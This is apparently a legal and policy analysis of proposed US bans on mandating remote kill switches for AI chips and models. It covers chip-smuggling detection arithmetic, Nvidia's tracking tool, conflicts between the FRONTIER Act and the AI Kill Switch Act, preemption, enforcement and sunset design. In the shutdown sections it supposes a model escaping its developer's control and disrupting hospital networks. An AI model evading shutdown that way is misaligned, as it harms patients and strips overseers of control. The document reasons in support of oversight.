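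The 96 percent figure gives every day of a chip's use equal weight, which overstates the benefit of disabling it. New AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so an old chip soon matters less. If the importance of a day's use halves every nine months, disabling the chip on day 60 prevents about 86 percent of its use, weighted by importance. Disabling it after a year prevents only about 38 percent, compared with 75 percent when all days count equally. A kill switch therefore loses much of its value if the investigation is slow.

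#### Adding the chance of detection

Officials can disable only the chips they discover. Let *d* be the chance that they discover a diverted chip by day 60, and let *r* be the share of would-be smuggling that the risk of detection deters. Using the simple count of days:

prevented with detection alone = *r*

prevented with detection and disabling = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *d* × 96%

The table uses Epoch AI's range for *d*, although that range describes eventual discovery, and discovery within 60 days is probably rarer.

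| Chance of detection | Share deterred | Use prevented by detection alone | Use prevented by detection and disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 25% | 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 79% |
| 25% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 93% |

Disabling diverted chips adds most when officials find nearly all of them but smuggling continues anyway. It adds little when officials find few of them, or when the fear of being caught already deters most would-be smugglers. Improving detection is therefore worthwhile whether or not the law allows disabling.

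Whether detection is enough depends on how much smuggling the legislature will accept. If the goal is to cut illicit use by half, detection alone succeeds only if it deters at least 50 percent of smuggling. If smuggled chips had a 25 percent chance of being detected and could then be disabled, deterring 34 percent would be enough. The formula slightly understates the case for disabling because it assumes the switch deters no one, when buyers would presumably pay less for a chip that might be disabled. It also assumes that the switch works, though a skilled owner would try to defeat it.

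#### Where deterrence comes from

According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys $1 million worth and resells them at 1.5 times the price gains $500,000 before expenses. If the chance of being caught is 25 percent, the fine has to exceed $2 million before the average loss outweighs the gain. At 10 percent, it has to exceed $5 million.

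The act treats violations as violations of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, as passed, allows civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. In this example, that only just reaches the break-even point at 25 percent. Criminal sentences of up to 20 years are more frightening, but prosecutors have to find a person to charge. Transformer described shell companies that import chips legally into a third country, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. Selling the chips inside China is not a crime there, so the final sellers and buyers have little to fear from American law.

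Refusing further sales may achieve more than fines. Suppose a middleman diverts 1,000 chips a month for a year, and officials find out after two months. Refusing to sell him any more prevents the diversion of 10,000 of the 12,000 chips, or 83 percent, without disabling any chips. If he takes all 12,000 in one shipment and vanishes, refusing further sales prevents none of the diversion.

Large schemes have looked more like a middleman buying steadily over time. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on toward China. The scheme allegedly grew over time, so early detection would have given suppliers a chance to cut it off. According to Epoch AI, the export bureau placed a hold on shipments to the company, but the public indictment came long afterward. Refusing a customer also works only while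 officials can recognize it. If the same people return under a new company name, the supplier has to discover them again.

On these figures, detection could be enough against repeat diverters who depend on a known supplier, if checks are frequent and someone acts on them quickly. It is much less effective than disabling when a single large shipment goes to a buyer American courts cannot reach. Congress can reasonably accept that gap because of the dangers of a kill switch, but the act's supporters should not claim that tracking itself stops diversion.

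### What companies might do voluntarily

A ban on requiring a mechanism still lets companies adopt it, so they might voluntarily perform a safety function that the ban leaves unfilled. Nvidia even turned Fleet Intelligence from an optional tool into a condition for some foreign cloud providers. It made the tool generally available in May 2026, free of charge.

The tool strengthens detection. A small program on each server sends data to Nvidia's cloud service, which can check daily or on demand that a chip is genuine and its configuration unaltered. Comparing these records, or counts from site inspections, with sales can expose a large gap. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, and Megaspeed says it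 complies with export laws, but officials would have reason to ask where the chips went.

Customers may accept the tool if it helps them get chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, said the company would install the tool if promising to do so would get shipments approved. The executive also worried that new export rules were slowing business with honest customers. Such a customer adopts the tool because the government controls access to the chips, so how much companies do "voluntarily" may depend on the threat of regulation.

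Some companies have their own reasons to track chips. Tom's Hardware cited two sources who said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses a similar method to follow its in-house chips between data centers and guard against theft. Alphabet loses money if someone steals those chips, whereas a chipmaker has already been paid for a chip that its customer smuggles and so has less reason to look for it.

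#### Gaps in Nvidia's tool

The roughly 100,000 processors that Fleet Intelligence covered in November would make up only about 1 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's figures, even if each had the power of two or three H100s. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the number of chips covered doesn't measure how well the tool prevents diversion, and that Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the new condition or the exact method of checking location in audits.

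The check that a chip is genuine works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Epoch AI estimates that the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, made up about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024. Researchers have already demonstrated signed location checks on the H100, so the chip itself is not the obstacle. A legal requirement could make Nvidia extend the check to Hopper chips, while a voluntary program leaves the decision to the company.

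The condition also applies only to certain cloud providers. C4ADS (2026) traced restricted chips to China through university purchases and transshipment (changing vehicles or paperwork on the way to another country) in Southeast Asia. A rule for cloud companies might not cover either route.

Voluntary adoption of Nvidia's tool does not provide a way to stop chips from working, because the tool only reads data and the company rejects remote disabling. Nvidia could also relax the tracking condition once Congress loses interest. A legislature that relies on voluntary action to replace a banned requirement should ask for regular figures on how many exported chips the tool covers, and state the level of coverage below which it will legislate. The Chip Security Act would make some form of detection compulsory, although the Secretary could waive its requirements in limited circumstances, including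 an undue burden on American competitiveness.

### A hypothetical ban on required model shutdown

Suppose a legislature wanted to prevent catastrophic harm from AI models but barred officials from requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. Developers would still have reasons to be careful, since victims could sue and regulators could fine them. Monitoring and incident reports would still reveal some failures, victims could restore their systems from backups, and courts could punish negligence afterward.

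The breadth of the ban would determine how much of the stopping function remained. If the ban covered only complete shutdown, officials could still require a developer to slow the model, suspend accounts, disable one capability or return to an earlier version. Those controls might limit the harm from a misused account, but they would be much less reliable against a model that was evading its developer's control, because they leave some version of the system running. If the ban covered any required interruption, officials would have to depend on the company that owned the servers or on whatever controls the developer had chosen to build.

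Detection is a worse substitute for prevention here than it is for chips, where officials can respond to a violation by refusing later shipments. If a model would otherwise attack hospital computers for ten hours, stopping it after one hour prevents 90 percent of the attack time, while detecting it without being able to stop it prevents none. A fine might make the developer more careful next time, but it can't influence a model that is already out of control.

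Voluntary action would help more than it does with chips, because a developer that hosts its own model can turn off the servers. But officials could no longer require the developer to test the shutdown procedure, decide in advance who may use it, or prepare a backup for hospitals that rely on the model. They might discover during an emergency that switching off one data center only moved the model's work to another.

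The ban would make almost no difference for copies of released weights, because the developer can't stop those anyway. But if the legislature also banned requirements to disable chips, it would remove the only technical means left of stopping those copies, so it should check what the two bans together leave of the safety objective.

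## Fitting a ban to other law, enforcing it and revising it

The AI Kill Switch Act and the Chip Security Act clause can both be law, because the Kill Switch Act covers models that developers run and the clause covers exported chips. A developer could obey a shutdown order even if no chip had a remote switch. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, also joined Huizenga in introducing the Chip Security Act, although that version did not yet contain the clause.

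### A broader ban that would conflict

Suppose that Congress wanted something simpler than the chip clause and passed this instead:

> No officer or employee of the United States may require any person to install or maintain a mechanism for remotely shutting down an artificial intelligence system or the hardware on which it runs.

The AI Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to impose almost exactly that requirement. A court would first look for a reading that lets both laws operate. It might decide that a developer turning off its own servers is not acting "remotely", although that reading would be strained if the servers were far from the developer's offices.

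If that failed, the court would turn to two traditional rules of interpretation. A specific law normally prevails over a general one, and a later law over an earlier one. These rules can conflict. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a 1934 hiring preference for Native Americans at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, despite a 1972 law against racial discrimination in federal jobs. The older law was more specific, and Congress had not clearly meant to repeal it.

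| Order of enactment | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The broad ban, then the AI Kill Switch Act | The shutdown duty survives because it is both later and more specific |
| The AI Kill Switch Act, then the broad ban | The shutdown duty probably survives as an exception, as the preference did in *Mancari* |
| The AI Kill Switch Act, then the broad ban with the words "notwithstanding any other provision of law" | The ban probably prevails |
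| Both in one bill | The court probably treats the shutdown duty as an exception |

These are only probabilities, because a lawyer could argue that the ban is the more specific law. It applies to a single mechanism, while the AI Kill Switch Act also covers incident reports and account suspensions. Congress could avoid the argument by stating that the ban does not apply to a person's ability to stop a model they operate.

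#### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

Two pending bills already conflict in this way. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, the same day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a very powerful model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This is roughly a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage.

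Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a model on that ground. Other laws would authorize such limits only if they "expressly" referred to Section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act does not.

If Congress passed both bills as introduced, the Department of Homeland Security, which would run the shutdown program, could lose authority to order a shutdown as the danger grew. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and disrupts a hospital network, and 12 people die. The department could order a shutdown if it feared a few more deaths. If it feared hundreds, the developer could argue that the order rested on an imminent catastrophic risk and that only the Commerce Department could issue it.

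Homeland Security could reply that it was responding to an incident that had already happened, but that would be hard to maintain if the order was meant to prevent further deaths. The department would have a better argument if Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act after the other bill, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that one Congress cannot require a later one to use particular words. A cross-reference in either bill would remove the problem.

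### Preemption as a ban on state-chosen means

Federal law can let states pursue a safety objective but stop them from requiring a particular way to reach it. For example, a 1984 federal standard let carmakers use either airbags or automatic belts while the requirement phased in. Alexis Geier, who was injured in a 1987 Honda Accord, sued under District of Columbia law because the car had no airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the suit 5–4 because the federal government had deliberately sought a mix of devices, and a local duty to install airbags would have taken away carmakers' choice.

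A federal rule that gives manufacturers a choice does not always preempt state lawsuits. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a lap-only seat belt that the federal standard permitted, because preserving the manufacturer's choice of belt was not an important federal objective. If Congress wants chipmakers to be free to choose among audits, attestations and location checks, it should state that the choice is one of the law's purposes.

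Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would expressly preempt state law by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. The word "new" fits that aim badly because California enacted its law in 2025 and could argue that an obligation already in force is not new.

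Section 9(b) doesn't mention shutdown, so a state could probably still require developers to be able to stop their models. But it could not make them hire an outside auditor to test the shutdown control.

#### The November outline

On November 19, 2026, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill, but the full text has not been released. The bill would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and displace weaker ones, an approach called floor preemption. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

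A Utah bill, HB 286, helps show the difference. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

| State measure | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November outline |
|---|---|---|
| A public safety plan, as in Utah's bill | Barred | Allowed if it is more protective than the federal duty |
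| Incident reports to a state office | Barred | Allowed if more protective |
| An audit rule weaker than the federal one | Barred | Barred |
| A child protection plan for chatbots | Probably allowed, under the exception for minors | Probably allowed |
| A duty to be able to shut a model down | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The "more protective" standard will be hard to apply. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only for deaths, while federal law allows 15 days but covers every loss of control. Someone would have to decide which law protects people better, and the choice of who decides would matter to both critics and supporters of the outline.

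The industry complains that a floor leaves companies with many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is much less persuasive, because most of the savings are extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption. But 203 state lawmakers signed a letter in June warning that companies would use even a three-year freeze to challenge state laws in court.

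A national ban on kill-switch mandates could not be a floor that states may exceed, because a state that required a kill switch in every chip would call its law more protective, and the law would survive. The redrafted chip clause has a related gap, because it restrains only federal officers. To close it, Congress would have to forbid states to impose the same requirement. It should also give chipmakers a right to sell chips without the mechanism, because the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress can displace state law by regulating private parties but cannot simply order state legislatures not to legislate.

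### Foreign duties that point the other way

Congress can't preempt Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which also applies to American companies that sell high-risk AI systems in the EU. It requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene, or halt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves the system in a safe state. The EU's "digital omnibus" package delays this requirement from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses, such as hiring. It sets a date of August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.

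An American ban on *requiring* shutdown controls would not conflict with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A company could build the stop procedure for Europe and would probably keep it in the American version too, since maintaining two versions costs money. A ban on *using* such controls would force the company to make a separate product for Europe or leave the European market.

The redrafted chip clause does not have this problem. Article 14 regulates AI systems, and the person who presses the stop button usually works for the hospital or employer using the system, so no outsider gains control over somebody else's hardware.

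A foreign government could still demand kill switches in the chips it imports. Congress could forbid American companies to comply, as it already forbids them to join certain foreign boycotts. This would protect the principle, but the companies would lose those sales, and the foreign government might instead buy Chinese chips that have kill switches.

### Who can enforce a ban

Suppose the redrafted prohibition is law and the Commerce Department still makes a kill switch a condition of an export license. The chipmaker has the clearest right to sue because it must build the switch or lose the sale, but it may prefer to comply quietly because the same department decides its other applications. A foreign buyer has more reason to object, but an American court might find its injury too speculative until somebody disables a chip. An advocacy group would normally need a member whom the condition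 harms in order to sue.

In an ordinary case under the Administrative Procedure Act, the court would ask whether the department had exceeded its authority. Courts used to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now use their own judgment, though an agency's expertise can help to persuade them. The court would therefore decide for itself whether an expiring license is a "remote disabling mechanism".

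Congress can still give an agency discretion, and a court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and explained its decision. If the statute lets the Secretary define "remote disabling mechanism" by rule, the official whom the ban is meant to restrain would decide much of what it covers.

#### The export-law exemption

*Loper Bright* would not help a chipmaker much, because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export decisions from the kind of judicial review that case governs. A chipmaker that defied the condition and faced a civil penalty would get a formal hearing inside the agency, but few companies would break export law to test the condition.

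The exemption has long had critics. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, called a similar exemption in the earlier export law unnecessary and recommended repealing it. The Conference wanted Congress to design court review that would burden foreign policy as little as possible. Congress still included the exemption in the 2018 law.

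Access to a court can also depend on which statute the agency cites. While the earlier export law was not in force, the government enforced the law's restrictions under an emergency economic powers act that does not address court review. The D.C. Circuit (2010) observed that the Administrative Procedure Act allows review under such a statute unless an exception applies, and the Commerce Department did not claim one.

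#### What a challenger gets from each kind of ban

A company that cannot get ordinary judicial review can still argue that the agency acted wholly outside the law. The Supreme Court described this route as very narrow in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). It is available only if the agency violated a specific prohibition in a statute and the challenger has no other adequate way to get review.

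The redraft would supply a specific prohibition. The June clause would not, because it is only a rule of construction.

Courts can enforce a funding bar while it lasts. Congress has repeatedly forbidden the Justice Department to spend money on preventing states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that defendants who had fully complied with those state laws could use the bar to stop their prosecutions. It also warned that Congress could restore the money later and the government could then prosecute the same conduct. A chipmaker would be in a similar position, because once a bar on funding kill-switch rules expired, the agency could issue one.

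The U.S. House of Representatives has a better model in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. If an official limits a model on catastrophic-risk grounds by any other route, the action is unenforceable and the developer can sue. The redrafted chip clause could borrow this as a fourth paragraph:

> (4) A requirement that violates paragraph (1) is unenforceable. A person who designs, sells or owns a covered integrated circuit product may bring a civil action for declaratory or injunctive relief in the United States District Court for the District of Columbia, notwithstanding section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

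Including owners would let foreign buyers who could show a real injury sue for themselves instead of relying on Nvidia to defend them. But the government might then have to discuss smuggling intelligence in court, and an owner with something to hide could sue to delay an investigation. The paragraph limits these risks by covering only disputes over remote disabling.

### Ways to revise a ban

A ban on a named technique does not adjust to new evidence by itself, whereas Montana's general test can. The interlock ban stayed in place for 38 years before Congress narrowed it. Drafters can prompt earlier reconsideration in several ways, but each makes the ban less reliable for buyers.

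| Provision | How it helps | What a buyer can't be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset date | The ban ends unless the legislature renews it | Whether the ban will outlast the chips |
| Waiver | An official can lift the rule in a defined situation | Whether the official will use the power |
| Scheduled review | Legislators get new evidence at a known time | Very little, since a review changes no law |
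| Emergency exception | Officials can act when delay is dangerous | What officials will treat as an emergency |

#### Sunset dates

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft would have frozen many state AI laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's transparency and audit duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them. Giving the freeze and the duties the same expiry date is sensible, because neither side can keep only the part it favors by blocking a vote on renewal.

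A sunset clause can also take effect by accident. The EU's temporary permission for voluntary message scanning lapsed in April 2026 because legislators had not agreed on a replacement.

If a ban expires on a fixed date, chips bought earlier could lose its protection while still in use. Suppose the ban expires at the end of 2031 and a company in Singapore buys chips in 2030 that should last four years. From 2032, officials could require the manufacturer to add a kill switch through a firmware update. Congress could avoid this by protecting every chip exported before the expiry date for as long as it works. Buyers could then rely on the protection, but the government would be unable to add switches to those chips if the technology improved.

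#### Waivers

The waiver in the Chip Security Act is narrow. According to the June text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary must find all of the following:

- The security mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
- They are inconsistent with national security interests.
- The Secretary's other export powers have not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips that the act doesn't cover.

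The Secretary must also consult three other departments and give Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand. The text sets no end date for a waiver.

The act lets the Secretary waive "any requirements of this section", which allows the Secretary to release companies from a mandate. A ban on requiring something restrains the Secretary instead. If the ban were placed in the same section, a government lawyer could argue that it is one of the requirements the Secretary may waive, which would let the Secretary lift a limit on the Secretary's own power. The redraft should therefore state that the waiver does not cover the ban. If Congress wants the ban to be waivable, it can reserve that decision for a vote of both chambers.

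#### Scheduled reviews

Each of the Chip Security Act's four assessments of possible enhancements must cover a method's cost, its effect on chip performance, any new vulnerabilities it introduces, and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. Congress would need the same facts to judge a kill switch.

The act does not require anyone to consider whether the kill-switch clause is still justified, and the assessments stop after the fourth even though the requirements continue. Congress could add that question to the assessments and continue them for as long as the ban lasts. Someone outside the Commerce Department should answer it, because the department would otherwise be judging a limit on its own power. The FRONTIER Act gives the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, the comparable job of reporting every year on the market for AI auditors.

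A review of a ban works best if it arrives about a year before the ban's sunset date. It gives legislators newer evidence for the renewal vote than they had when they passed the ban, and they could ignore that evidence if there were no sunset date.

#### Emergency exceptions

An exception to a ban needs limits on time as well as purpose. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on current facts. Congress must receive a copy of each order within three days. A ban on general monitoring could include an exception with similar limits, such as one that lets an official require AI companies to preserve all recent conversations for a few weeks after an attack.

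Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. Even with a time limit, a company might therefore obey a provisional order for 45 days without a hearing before a judge.

### A checklist for a finished draft

1. **Is a ban better than silence?** Check that some agency could require the mechanism and might use that power badly.
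2. **Does the law state the safety objective as a duty?** If it does not, regulators may abandon the objective along with the mechanism.
3. **Who could still impose the mechanism?** Check other departments, the states, courts and private suppliers.
4. **What could a determined official do the next day?** Try a license condition, an incentive, an informal request and an older statute.
5. **Does the definition sort real cases correctly?** Committee members should vote on a written list that includes an expiring license, a security update and a developer stopping its own model.
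6. **Which means remain, and who will pay for them?** Include the staff who investigate failed checks.
7. **Does another law require what the draft forbids?** Search pending bills as well as statutes, and write down which one prevails.
8. **Can a company obey the draft and still sell abroad?** This matters mainly for bans on use.
9. **Who can sue, and in which court?** For export rules, the answer may be nobody unless the draft overrides the exemption from review.
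10. **When will someone reconsider the ban, and with what data?** The official whom the ban restrains should not control the review or the waiver.
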